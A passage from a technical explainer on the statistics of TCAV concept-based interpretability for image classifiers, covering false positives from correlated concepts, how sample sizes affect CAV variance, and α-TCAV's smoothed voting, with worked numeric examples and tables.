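| The CAV is noise | Runs with fresh random sets give similar scores |
| The layer does not encode the concept | The concept classifier recognises new pictures better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels do |
| The prediction does not depend on the concept | The output changes when the concept changes and everything else stays the same |

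Evidence against one of these three hypotheses may not be evidence against the others. At best, the t-test provides evidence that the CAV is more than noise. But Nicolson and colleagues call a concept "meaningful" if its CAVs pass the test, and readers could take that to mean that any of the three has been rejected.

### Why a network encodes concepts it does not use

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the class labels. If a picture's colour has no bearing on its class, removing colour from the activations would do little to reduce those errors. Colour can then survive in the hidden layers as a by-product of processing the pixels, and a linear classifier can detect it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use a property that a classifier can decode.

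A layer with d activations can hold a lot of information that the model does not use. A small step in activation space changes the logit only to the extent that it points along the gradient, so the d − 1 dimensions orthogonal to the gradient can encode other concepts without affecting the logit.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) traced a concept through the layers of a network that did not use it. They pasted a microscope lens onto photographs of skin and compared two VGG-16 image classifiers, one that had learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma and one that had never seen it in training. The early layers of both networks encoded the lens simply because it was in the pictures. In the last few layers, it remained prominent only in the network that had learned the shortcut.

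### Why a small overlap is enough

Suppose that the true direction of a concept is c, and that the network ignores it, so that ∇h · c = 0. The estimated CAV is off by some angle φ:

v = cos φ × c + sin φ × u

Here u is a direction at right angles to c that represents the error. The sensitivity is then

S(x) = sin φ × (∇h · u)

S(x) gets closer to zero as the CAV gets closer to perpendicular to the gradient, but its sign doesn't change. If the gradients at the class images are similar, S(x) has the same sign for every image and T is 0 or 1, whether the CAV is ten degrees or a thousandth of a degree from perpendicular.

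Errors from the random pictures average out over many runs, but an error from the concept pictures or the type of classifier recurs in every run, so the scores are similar and pass the t-test.

The choice of classifier alone can cause a recurring error. *Navigating Neural Space* demonstrates this with a model that has two activations and a gradient of (1, −1) everywhere. The concept moves the activations along (1, 1), which doesn't change the output. As an invented example, suppose the activations have a variance of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best linear classifier gives less weight to the noisier axis, so its CAV points along (0.5, 1), or (0.45, 0.89) after rescaling to length 1. The sensitivity is then 0.45 − 0.89, or about −0.45, for every image, so T is 0, which looks like a strong negative effect.

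A difference-of-means CAV avoids this error, but any CAV is misleading if the concept pictures also differ from the comparison pictures in something that the network does use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected pictures that concept classifiers wrongly accepted. These false positives suggest that the "building" classifier had partly learned to detect sky and the "car" classifier had partly learned to detect roads.

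Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured how serious this problem can be. They created BARS, a set of pictures that each show one red or green bar, and trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. To find the true effect of colour, they changed only the colour of each bar and averaged the change in the output.

When colour was unrelated to orientation, colour's true effect and TCAV's estimate of its importance were both zero. When 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars were red, the true effect was still 0.00, but the TCAV score was 0.76. With a 90/10 split, the network still ignored colour, but the score was 1.0.

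An orientation imbalance in the CAV's training pictures could explain these scores. If the pictures have the same 60/40 split, 60% of the red ones show horizontal bars, compared with 40% of the green ones. The average red picture minus the average green picture then contains a fifth of the difference between horizontal and vertical, or four fifths with a 90/10 split. The network responds strongly to orientation and not at all to colour, so orientation determines the sign of the directional derivative. Using equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in each colour would remove this error.

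### Colour in a network that detects orientation

Schrouff and colleagues got significant scores for colour even without such an imbalance. They used noisy 100 by 100 pixel BARS images in which colour was independent of orientation. Their network had three fully connected layers with ReLU units and 50% dropout after each layer. It predicted orientation with 99.97% accuracy on the training images and 100% on the test images. Changing a bar's colour changed the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average.

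All three layers nevertheless encoded colour. In every layer, the colour CAVs separated red from green on held-out pictures with an AUC of 100%, and the orientation CAVs separated horizontal from vertical equally well. The sensitivities for orientation were positive in all three layers. Those for colour were smaller, and were positive in the first two layers and negative in the last. Colour was significant in two of the three layers.

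The null distribution came from CAVs trained on shuffled labels, with a Bonferroni correction for layers and concepts. Three layers and two concepts make six tests, so a significance level of 0.05 would become about 0.008. Multiple testing is therefore unlikely to explain the significant scores. Shuffling also cannot show whether the model uses the concepts, because it only tests whether the labels are interchangeable, and "red" and "green" clearly are not interchangeable in these layers.

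The change of sign suggests that the scores do not describe the effect of colour. The colour CAV points from red to green in every layer. Turning red bars green cannot both raise and lower the average output for "vertical", so the sign is probably wrong in at least one layer.

### Objects pasted on scenes

Schrouff and colleagues' second experiment used more realistic pictures from BAM, a dataset introduced in Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). Each picture shows one of ten objects, such as a dog or a backpack, pasted onto one of ten scenes, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Every object appears in every scene equally often. One network learns to name the object and another to name the scene. When Yang and Kim removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance level, while the scene network's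 accuracy rose slightly, from 94% to 95.5%.

Yang and Kim compare the two networks with the Model Contrast Score (MCS), which is a concept's score in the network that needs it minus its score in the one that doesn't. Schrouff and colleagues use a version that covers several classes:

MCS = T(network that needs the concept) − max T(network that does not)

The maximum is over the second network's classes, and both terms use only correctly classified images. For the TCAV score, the ideal MCS is 0.5, because the concept should score 1 where it matters and 0.5 where it doesn't. An MCS of 0 typically means that the irrelevant concept also scored 1 for some class, while an MCS of 1 means that it scored 0 for every class.

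The table shows median scores over bootstrap resamples. The BARS rows compare the orientation network with one trained to detect colour, giving orientation first. The BAM rows give the range over three objects and three scenes in a ResNet-50. The last column uses Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which adds up slopes from a baseline. ICS has no ideal value, but a higher MCS is better.

| Dataset and layer | MCS with TCAV score (ideal 0.5) | MCS with ICS |
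|---|---|---|
| BARS, first | 0.00, 0.93 | 0.36, 0.41 |
| BARS, second | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.33, 0.45 |
| BARS, third | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.42, 0.56 |
| BAM, conv3 | 0.04 to 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.25 |
| BAM, conv4 | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.53 |
| BAM, conv5 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| BAM, last | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.92 |

With the TCAV score, five of the six 95% intervals for BARS run from 0 to 1, as do all six for conv5. Schrouff and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant concepts, whose scores tended to be either 0 or 1 and flipped between resamples. The exception in BARS is colour in the second layer, whose whole interval is at 0. The orientation network evidently gave colour as high a score as the colour network did, and it did so consistently, so a stability check would not catch the error.

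The average ICS of irrelevant concepts stayed close to 0. EfficientNet-B3 showed the same contrast between ICS and the TCAV score. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the original images to the CAV training data improved the MCS for ICS in most layers but did not consistently help the TCAV score.

ICS does not always do better than the TCAV score. In conv4, the median MCS for the TCAV score was fairly close to 0.5, though the intervals were wide. In conv3, five of the six intervals for ICS include 0, so it could not reliably distinguish relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. The BAM results in the table also use a concept-forgetting baseline, which subtracts some of the concept from the activations. The values for the last layer drop to between 0.15 and 0.21 with a black image as the baseline, and to between 0.03 and 0.06 with a baseline at which the network is undecided.

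Yang and Kim had judged TCAV more favourably. It had the highest MCS of all the methods they tested, and it best tracked how important a pasted dog was to a series of scene networks. But they treat a higher MCS as always better, so TCAV would rate better if it gave an irrelevant concept a score of 0 instead of 0.5. They also averaged the scores over several layers and left out scores that failed a t-test at the 0.01 level, which may have hidden some of the flipping.

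*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) also found few false positives. It compared the TCAV scores of networks that estimate bone age, some of which had learned to rely on a planted signal such as a tag. The normal networks did not appear to rely on these signals. Like the MCS, this test compares networks, which can cancel errors they share.

### Controlled tests from 2026

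In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested TCAV on a control network trained with shuffled melanoma labels. Such a network has learned nothing about melanoma, so they expected the medical concepts to have little effect on it. They measured each effect as the mean TCAV score minus the mean random score. Before the test, they decided that the control's largest effect should be less than 25% of the typical largest effect in real melanoma classifiers. It was 83% with their own TCAV code and 89% with Captum. In Captum, which they ran only on late layers, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

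These percentages are not false positive rates, and they come from a single control network. A network trained on shuffled labels still computes something from the image, so its output may really depend on a concept such as pigmentation. But the control network's logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12 on real test images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, and TCAV scores cannot reflect that difference in scale. Two other methods also failed the control, with ratios of about 2% on the original scale but 45% and 47% after correcting for scale. Rahman and colleagues therefore do not use this control to rank the methods.

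Rane and colleagues tested concepts that were absent from the training data. They added a timestamp to test pictures and measured its importance to a network that had never seen one. A standard CAV method gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance, and this share varied widely between similar test sets. An equal split among the 18 concepts and classes would give each 5.6%. These results are importance scores, not significance tests. A network can react to an object it has never seen, but that would not explain why the importance changed so much between test sets.

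### Is a tiny effect a false positive?

One could reply that the significant results for colour are correct. Changing the colour of a bar changed the output by 0.0011, so the hypothesis of exactly zero effect is false and a sensitive test should reject it. The pasted objects in BAM also have a small real effect. Yang and Kim found that removing them made the scene network more confident in most pictures, presumably because they cover part of the scene. On this view, the test is sound and the mistake is to assume that a statistically significant effect is an important one.

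This reply is right about the logic of testing, but it assumes that the test detected the tiny effect of colour. A derivative along a CAV measures sensitivity to that direction, which may include features other than the intended concept. In BARS, changing the orientation moves the probability by nearly 1, about 900 times as much as changing the colour. If both changes move the activations by similar distances and the output responds linearly, orientation contributes as much as colour to the derivative when a colour CAV leans toward orientation by only 0.06 degrees. At any larger angle, orientation can determine the sign. Real CAVs are unlikely to be that accurate, and the change of sign between layers also suggests that the test detected something other than colour.

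The scores also barely reflected the size of real effects. Goyal and colleagues found that the true effect of colour ranged from 0.00 to 0.58 across BARS networks with different imbalances, while the TCAV scores ranged only from 0.76 to 1.00.

### What an effect-size threshold would add

An analyst could replace the null hypothesis of no effect with one of no effect larger than some threshold Δ:

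|E| ≤ Δ

Here E is an effect measured in meaningful units, such as the average change in class probability when the concept changes by a realistic amount. Suppose the threshold Δ is 0.01 and the estimate of E is 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0002. An ordinary test gives a statistic of 0.001/0.0002 = 5, which is highly significant. But the 95% confidence interval, from 0.0006 to 0.0014, lies entirely below Δ, so the analyst can call the effect negligible, and more runs would strengthen that conclusion.

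A threshold on the TCAV score, such as T > 0.9, would not work because an irrelevant concept can score 1. The threshold has to apply to a measure that keeps the magnitudes of the directional derivatives.

Control networks can help set the threshold. Rahman and colleagues did this for their method, which uses an image generator to change medical concepts in pictures. They trained each control network to detect one concept. For each network, they subtracted the largest effect of any other concept from the effect of the target concept and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the logits. They compared these margins with those of 18 networks trained on shuffled labels.

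For two concepts, all eight control networks had larger margins than any of the 18. For a third, seven of the eight did, and for a fourth, the margins were close to 0. An ordinary significance test had shown positive effects in 13% of the cases tested in the shuffled-label networks. However, Rahman and colleagues chose the margin after seeing their results and did not apply it to TCAV.

A threshold also cannot correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. With the 90/10 split in BARS, a difference-of-means CAV for colour can contain four fifths of the difference between horizontal and vertical. Its mean derivative would pass almost any threshold, even though the network ignores colour.

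## How many concept, random and class examples are enough

A CAV can also point in the wrong direction if the analyst trains it on too few pictures. How many are enough depends on four sample sizes, which are easy to confuse. For example, some figure captions by Wenkmann and Garreau describe N, their count of random examples, as "the number of examples per concept set".

| Sample size | Source of uncertainty | Does the standard t-test include it? |
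|---|---|---|
| n concept examples, often 30 to 50 | Which striped pictures the analyst happened to collect | No |
| N random examples per run | Which random pictures went into a single CAV | Yes, through the scatter between runs |
| m class images | Which zebra pictures the analyst scored | No |
| R runs | How far the average score is from its long-run value | Yes |

Every run reuses the same n concept pictures and m class images, so the variation between runs doesn't measure the errors that come from having a limited number of each. Adding runs lowers the p-value without reducing these errors.

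### More random pictures make the vector more stable

Wenkmann and Garreau studied the effect of adding random pictures while keeping the concept pictures fixed. This matches common practice, because a typical concept in Broden, a collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples, while ImageNet can supply about a million random pictures.

The result is easiest to see for the difference-of-means CAV. The average concept activation is a constant here, so all the variation comes from the average random activation. Before rescaling to length 1, the total variance of the vector is

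Var(v) = tr(Σ) / N

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the individual activations across random pictures. Ten times as many random pictures give a tenth of the variance, and the formula is exact for every N.

Logistic regression has no such formula, but Wenkmann and Garreau prove that √N (v_N − v_∞) approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance as N grows, where v_N is the weight vector trained on N random pictures and v_∞ is its limit. The variance of v_N therefore falls as 1/N, given a further technical condition that keeps rare extreme vectors from dominating it. They prove a similar theorem for hinge loss, the default in the released code. The sensitivity S(x) is a weighted sum of the entries of v_N, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

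The theorem for logistic regression assumes that the weight vector converges and that the random pictures surround the average concept picture, so that in every direction some of them lie beyond it. Wenkmann and Garreau illustrate the second assumption with a two-dimensional plot of tabular data, but a point that is surrounded in two dimensions can be outside the data when a third is added. A concept that a linear classifier could separate perfectly from every possible random picture would violate this assumption, because no random picture would lie beyond the concept average on the concept side.

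### Why the score can stay noisy

A more stable CAV doesn't necessarily give a more stable TCAV score, because the score depends only on the sign of each class image's sensitivity. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to "borderline points", class images whose sensitivity is at or near zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign for such an image, however many random images were used to train the CAV.

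Part of this argument follows from the theorem. The sign of an image's sensitivity eventually stops changing if the sensitivity approaches a nonzero value as N grows. If it approaches exactly zero, the remaining noise is equally likely to make it positive or negative, so the image counts toward T about half the time at any large N. Images with a gradient of zero are an exception, because their sensitivity is always exactly zero. Borderline images share a CAV, so their signs can flip together, and averaging over many of them does not remove the noise.

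The heuristic part is the claim that real classes contain enough borderline images to keep the variance of T from falling. Wenkmann and Garreau offer it as an intuition, and it blurs the difference between "at zero" and "near zero". Schnoor and colleagues give the variance of a single image's vote, assuming normally distributed noise:

Φ(√N μ/σ) × [1 − Φ(√N μ/σ)]

Here μ is the image's mean sensitivity and σ is the noise that one random picture contributes. The table shows values calculated from this formula.

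| μ/σ | Variance of the vote, N = 10 | N = 300 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

An image stays undecided as N grows only if its mean sensitivity is exactly zero, which would be a coincidence in a finite set of class images. An image with μ/σ = 0.05 does settle, but slowly. If the mean sensitivities of a class are spread smoothly around zero, the share of undecided images shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the variance of T should eventually fall too. A plateau between 10 and 300 random pictures is therefore compatible with the argument, but it doesn't show that the variance would stay level at larger N.

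### What the experiments found

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. For each setting they trained a batch of CAVs on freshly drawn random sets, calculated the variance across the batch and repeated the procedure several times. The data covered four areas:

- **Images:** stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet-50.
- **Tabular data:** "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts income from census records.
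- **Text:** positive, negative and neutral adjectives in the language models BERT and SmolLM2, using film reviews.
- **Images with text:** the same visual patterns in CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two models that process both.

The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N in all four areas, most clearly for difference-of-means CAVs. The variance of T levelled off immediately or after a short decline.

Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b to many of these results, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited random images. The fits suggest that borderline images only partly explain the plateau. The table shows two quantities calculated from these fits for ResNet-50 at N = 300, with the earlier of two layers first.

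| Classifier | Share of the CAV's variance due to b | Standard deviation of T |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 31%, 0% | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 80%, 78% | 0.04, 0.03 |
| Hinge loss | 98%, 99% | 0.06, 0.07 |

With hinge loss, adding random pictures beyond N = 300 would remove almost none of the CAV's remaining variance, which would explain why the score has stopped improving. The theorem can still hold, because it describes the limit of large N and assumes that the software finds the best-fitting classifier exactly. An image layer can have more than 100,000 activations, so 300 pictures may be far from that limit. The default training algorithm also processes pictures in random order, which could add variance.

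These standard deviations are small, but other models had much larger ones. For hinge-loss CAVs in a hidden layer of the income network, the fits imply a standard deviation of 0.24 for "female" and 0.32 for "male" at N = 300. Scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29.

### Many small runs or a few large ones

Wenkmann and Garreau conjecture that the variance of the mean score falls as 1/R when the runs use separate random sets. This assumes that the variance of a single score does not depend on N. To test the conjecture, they divided 2,000 rows of tabular data into different numbers of subsets, trained one CAV per subset and averaged the scores. The variance of the mean fell in line with 1/R as the number of subsets increased.

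The fitted curves show why splitting a fixed supply of random examples helps. If a single score has variance a/N + b, the mean of R scores has variance

(a/N + b) / R = a/(RN) + b/R

The first term depends only on the total number of random examples, RN, so splitting them does not increase it. The second term shrinks with every additional run. For one BERT layer with logistic regression, a = 0.329 and b = 0.0226, which gives these values for a total of 3,000 random examples:

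| Runs | Random examples per run | Standard deviation of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.049 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.029 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.014 |

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of random examples each to get a stable TCAV score. For a stable vector, for example to steer a model or remove a bias, they recommend using more random examples in each run. They add that the best balance between the number of runs and the number of examples per run depends on the implementation. In Captum, doubling the number of runs halved the variance but took about 1.5 times as long.

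The mean score can be stable but still biased, because small runs produce noisier CAVs, which pull the expected score toward 0.5. This is partly why Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split the budget into small runs.

### The error from a small concept set

All these results treat the concept pictures as given. If the analyst had collected 30 other striped pictures, the CAV would have been different. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, treat both sets as random and obtain the covariance of the difference-of-means CAV:

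Cov(v) = Σ_random / N + Σ_concept / n

Each Σ is the covariance of the activations within one set. The second term does not contain N, so adding random pictures does not change it. Extra runs don't change it either, because averaging the CAVs of R runs is equivalent to training one CAV on RN random pictures.

As an invented example, suppose that n = 30 and that both kinds of picture have a total variance of 1.

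| Random pictures | Variance with the concept set fixed | Variance including the concept set |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0333 | 0.0667 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0367 |
| 3,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0337 |

An analyst who repeats the procedure with the same striped pictures sees the variance fall by a factor of 100, even though the full variance only halves. Striped pictures may vary less than random ones, which would make the concept term smaller but still independent of N.

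The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many concept pictures are enough. Suppose the sensitivity of one zebra picture would be 0.2 with unlimited data, and a single striped picture adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 30 striped pictures and unlimited random ones, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√30 = 0.18, and the sign is wrong 14% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 68 striped pictures, or 271 if the sensitivity is 0.1 instead of 0.2. No single number works for every concept, because weaker effects need more examples to get the sign right.

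Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples in a supplementary experiment. In all four areas, larger concept sets generally gave more stable CAVs and sensitivities, but the variance of T was less predictable. They drew each set from the same pool, so larger sets probably overlapped more, which would also make the results look more stable.

Increasing n or N does not correct for poorly chosen pictures. In a skin-cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of contrast pictures could substantially change what a CAV represented.

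### Resampling the concept pictures

Bootstrapping the concept set shows how much the TCAV score depends on individual concept pictures. The analyst resamples the pictures many times, trains a CAV on each resample, and measures the spread of the resulting scores.

Schrouff and colleagues resampled the whole CAV training set in this way and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval. This produced the intervals from 0 to 1 for the networks trained on coloured bars. The intervals include the error from the concept pictures but do not separate it from other sampling errors.

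An analyst can separate the variance due to the concept pictures from the variance due to the random sets by pairing each resampled concept set with several random sets. In an invented example, 20 resampled concept sets are each paired with 10 random sets. For a given concept set, the scores have a variance of 0.010 across random sets, and the 20 concept-set averages have a variance of 0.011. Averaging over 10 random sets leaves 0.010/10 = 0.001 of random-set variance in each average, so the other 0.010 comes from the concept pictures, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. Doing 200 runs with the original concept set would give a standard error of √(0.010/200) = 0.007, about 14 times too small. In this case, finding more striped pictures would help more than doing more runs.

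The bootstrap has its own errors when n is small. A resample of 30 pictures contains only about 19 different ones on average. A hard-margin support vector machine ignores duplicates, so CAVs it learns from resamples would vary more than CAVs it learns from 30 new pictures. The bootstrap can also miss errors that all the pictures share. If every striped picture comes from the same fabric catalogue, so does every resample. A second concept set from another source would reveal that problem.

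### Class images that share one CAV

The number of class images, m, limits how precisely T describes the class. With 100 zebra pictures and a score of 0.7, the usual binomial formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046 and a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.79.

This interval answers a narrow question. If the zebra pictures are independent draws, it shows how much the score might change with other zebra pictures and the same CAV. It leaves out the error in the CAV, which affects all 100 pictures at once. Let τ be the share of all possible zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity for a given CAV, and let p be the average of τ over CAVs. The full variance is

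Var(T) = p(1 − p)/m + (1 − 1/m) Var(τ)

The binomial formula includes only the first term. If τ has a standard deviation of 0.1 across CAVs, the full standard error at p = 0.7 is 0.11, and the approximate interval widens to 0.49–0.91. With 1,000 zebra pictures, the binomial interval would shrink to 0.67–0.73, but the full interval would still be 0.50–0.90.

Schnoor and colleagues warn that variation between inputs doesn't measure the uncertainty of the CAV. To include both sources of variation, an analyst can resample the class, concept and random images in each repetition, using one CAV for all the class images in that repetition.

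### Examples per dimension

The number of activations in a layer, d, also affects how many training examples a CAV needs. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the ratio of training examples to d from 30 to 0.1, the contrast score for ICS on the coloured bars fell from 45% to 15%.

Even the lower ratio is high for TCAV. In a layer with 100,352 activations, a ratio of 0.1 would require about 10,000 examples. Fifty concept pictures give a ratio of 0.0005.

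Schrouff and colleagues suggest that CAVs from different samples diverge more when there are few examples per dimension. A simplified model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a layer has 100,000 activations that vary independently with a variance of 1, and the true averages of the concept and random pictures are 10 units apart. The cosine between the difference-of-means CAV and the true direction is then about

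1 / √(1 + d(1/n + 1/N)/10²)

| Concept pictures | Random pictures | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.85 |

Real activations are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller and the CAVs should be better than this. But the table again shows that extra random pictures help little when the concept set is small.

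A low cosine directly shrinks ICS because ICS uses a unit vector, which is then mostly noise. Only the noise along the gradient can change the sign of S(x), and in this model that noise does not grow with the layer width d. A concept with a strong effect can therefore keep the right sign in a wide layer. If the network ignores the concept, noise determines the sign at any width.

This may explain why adding flipped and recoloured copies of the CAV training images improved ICS more consistently than it improved the TCAV score. Even for ICS, Schrouff and colleagues found larger gains in later layers and only a marginal gain when the baseline was a black image.

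Augmented copies should also not count as new examples, because they add little information about how the concept varies. Ten versions of one striped picture all show the same stripes, although they can make a CAV less sensitive to brightness or orientation. When estimating uncertainty, the analyst should resample the original pictures and keep each one together with its copies. The alterations must preserve the concept. Changing the hue is harmless for "striped" but would ruin a CAV for "red".

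## Weighting each derivative by its uncertainty: α-TCAV

With few concept pictures, the sign of S(x) can be little better than a guess, but the TCAV score still counts it as a full vote for or against the concept. Schnoor and colleagues propose a graded vote instead. Their method, α-TCAV, passes each derivative through Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero:

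T_α = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(α S(xᵢ))

The positive number α controls how steeply the vote changes around zero. The table shows the formula applied to the ten sensitivities from the invented zebra example (0.8, 0.3, −0.2, 1.1, 0.05, 0.6, −0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7). Their ordinary score is 0.8.

| α | Vote for S = 0.05 | Vote for S = 1.1 | Vote for S = −0.4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
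| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

As α approaches 0, every vote approaches one half, so the score carries no information. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the ordinary count, except that a derivative of exactly zero gets half a vote.

No single α suits every layer. In a ResNet-50, Schnoor and colleagues found typical sensitivities of about 0.001 in an early layer and 0.01 in a late one. With α = 100, a typical positive vote would be 0.54 in the early layer and 0.84 in the late one, even if the analyst were equally sure of the derivative's sign in both layers. α should therefore depend on how noisy the derivatives are.

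### A model of one image

For a given class image, S(x) is random because the CAV depends on which examples the analyst drew. Schnoor and colleagues model S(x) as normally distributed. Its mean μ is the sensitivity that unlimited examples would give, and its standard deviation is the standard error, SE. If an analyst splits the same examples into R equal batches and trains a CAV on each, the standard error for each CAV is √R times as large, because each uses only 1/R of the data.

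Each way of voting then has a known distribution:

| Vote | Distribution | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, one CAV trained on all the examples | Bernoulli: always 0 or 1 | Φ(μ/SE) |
| Average of R yes-or-no votes, one per batch | Binomial, divided by R | Φ(μ/(√R SE)) |
| Φ(αS), one CAV trained on all the examples | Probit-normal: a normal variable passed through Φ | Φ(αμ/√(1 + α²SE²)) |

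Φ(αS) is the probability that S plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1/α is positive. The expected vote therefore equals that of a yes-or-no vote whose noise has a variance of SE² + 1/α². Smoothing is equivalent to adding this extra noise and averaging over it exactly, without drawing random numbers.

### Two ways to set α

One option is to add just enough noise to imitate the average of R runs. A batch has a noise variance of R × SE², so the added variance must be (R − 1) × SE², which gives

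α* = 1 / (SE √(R − 1))

The smooth vote then has exactly the same expected value as the average of R votes, and its variance is never larger. For a neutral image (μ = 0), the average has variance 1/(4R) and the smooth vote has variance arcsin(1/R)/(2π). The smooth vote's variance is 2/3 of the average's for two runs, and this ratio falls toward 2/π, or about 0.64, as R grows. In an earlier version of the paper, a logistic curve and approximate formulas gave a reduction of more than half. The exact formulas for Φ give a reduction of about a third for neutral images and more for images with a clear sign.

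The other option is

α† = 1 / SE

The vote is the Bayesian probability that μ is positive, given the observed S. With a flat prior, which treats all values of μ as equally plausible, the posterior distribution of μ is normal with mean S and standard deviation SE, so the vote is Φ(S/SE). An image whose sensitivity is one standard error above zero gets a vote of 0.84.

This number is also 1 minus the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that μ is zero or less. The Bayesian interpretation depends on the flat prior, which gives large effects as much weight as small ones. If the analyst expects sensitivities to scatter around zero with a standard deviation equal to SE, the probability for the same image drops from 0.84 to 0.76.

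Schnoor and colleagues illustrate the model with R = 5 and a signal-to-noise ratio, μ/SE, of 0.4. The next table gives the expected votes for this case and adds standard deviations and mean squared errors calculated from the same formulas. Because μ is positive, the correct vote is 1, and the mean squared errors are calculated relative to that value. The last column repeats the calculation for a ratio of 2.

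| Vote | Expected value | Standard deviation | Mean squared error, ratio 0.4 | Mean squared error, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes or no | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Average of five runs | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Smooth, α* | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Smooth, α† | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the signal is weak, a yes-or-no vote does worse than always answering 0.5, and the graded votes do only slightly better. When the signal is strong, averaging five runs gives nearly three times the error of a single CAV, while α† adds almost no error. No α is best in both cases. The claim that α† is optimal refers to the squared error averaged over the flat prior. The ordinary sign already minimizes the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, but it doesn't show how close the decision was.

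### From one image to a class

The standard error differs between images, even though they all share a CAV. A sensitivity of 0.3 is strong evidence of a positive sign if its standard error is 0.1 and weak evidence if its standard error is 1. The class-level version of α-TCAV therefore divides each sensitivity by its own standard error before smoothing:

T_κ = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(κ S(xᵢ) / SEᵢ)

Setting κ = 1 gives the posterior probabilities, and κ = 1/√(R − 1) matches the average of R runs.

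For a difference-of-means CAV, the standard error follows from the covariance formula that Schnoor and colleagues derived in *Concept activation vectors*. Write gᵢ for the gradient at image i and a for the activations of a training picture. Before the CAV is rescaled to length 1, S(xᵢ) is the average of gᵢ · a over the concept pictures minus its average over the random pictures, so

SEᵢ² = (variance of gᵢ · a over concept pictures)/n + (variance of gᵢ · a over random pictures)/N

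S(xᵢ)/SEᵢ is thus Welch's t for comparing the two sets of pictures on the quantity gᵢ · a. Suppose this quantity averages 0.5 with a variance of 1 over 30 striped pictures, and 0.2 with a variance of 2 over 300 random ones. The sensitivity is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the standard error is √(1/30 + 2/300) = 0.2. The ratio is 1.5, so the image gets a vote of 0.93.

Treating the striped pictures as fixed would remove the first term, reducing the standard error to 0.08 and raising the vote to an overconfident 0.9999. Other classifiers have no formula this simple, so the analyst would have to estimate the standard errors another way, such as by resampling both sets of pictures.

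The earlier version of the paper estimated the noise from the spread of S(x) over the class images. That spread mostly reflects real differences between zebra pictures and doesn't vanish as the analyst adds training examples, so the votes would never become certain. If every zebra picture had the same sensitivity, the estimated noise would be zero and every vote would be 0 or 1, even if the CAV was trained on very few pictures.

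With κ = 1, the class score is the expected share of class images whose underlying sensitivity is positive, but it does not show how certain that share is. A score of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the images are clearly positive and the rest clearly negative, or that all the images share one sign, which has a 60% chance of being positive. A histogram of the votes distinguishes the two cases.

For a class, the variance is still guaranteed to be no larger than that of averaged runs, but the reduction can be small. For 100 neutral images and R = 5, the model gives a reduction of 36% if the errors in the images' sensitivities are perfectly correlated, 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and only 5% at 0.5. At 0.5, the main advantage is that the analyst trains one CAV instead of five.

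### Should the analyst split the examples over many runs?

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed supply of random pictures over several runs because the variance of the averaged score falls as 1/R, where R is the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend training one CAV on all the pictures and smoothing the votes. They accept that averaging lowers the overall variance but object that smaller batches make each CAV noisier, which pulls the expected score toward 0.5.

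The model shows both effects. Each cell in the table gives the expected vote for one image, followed by its standard deviation. The total number of examples stays the same.

| Runs | Signal-to-noise ratio 0.4 | Signal-to-noise ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
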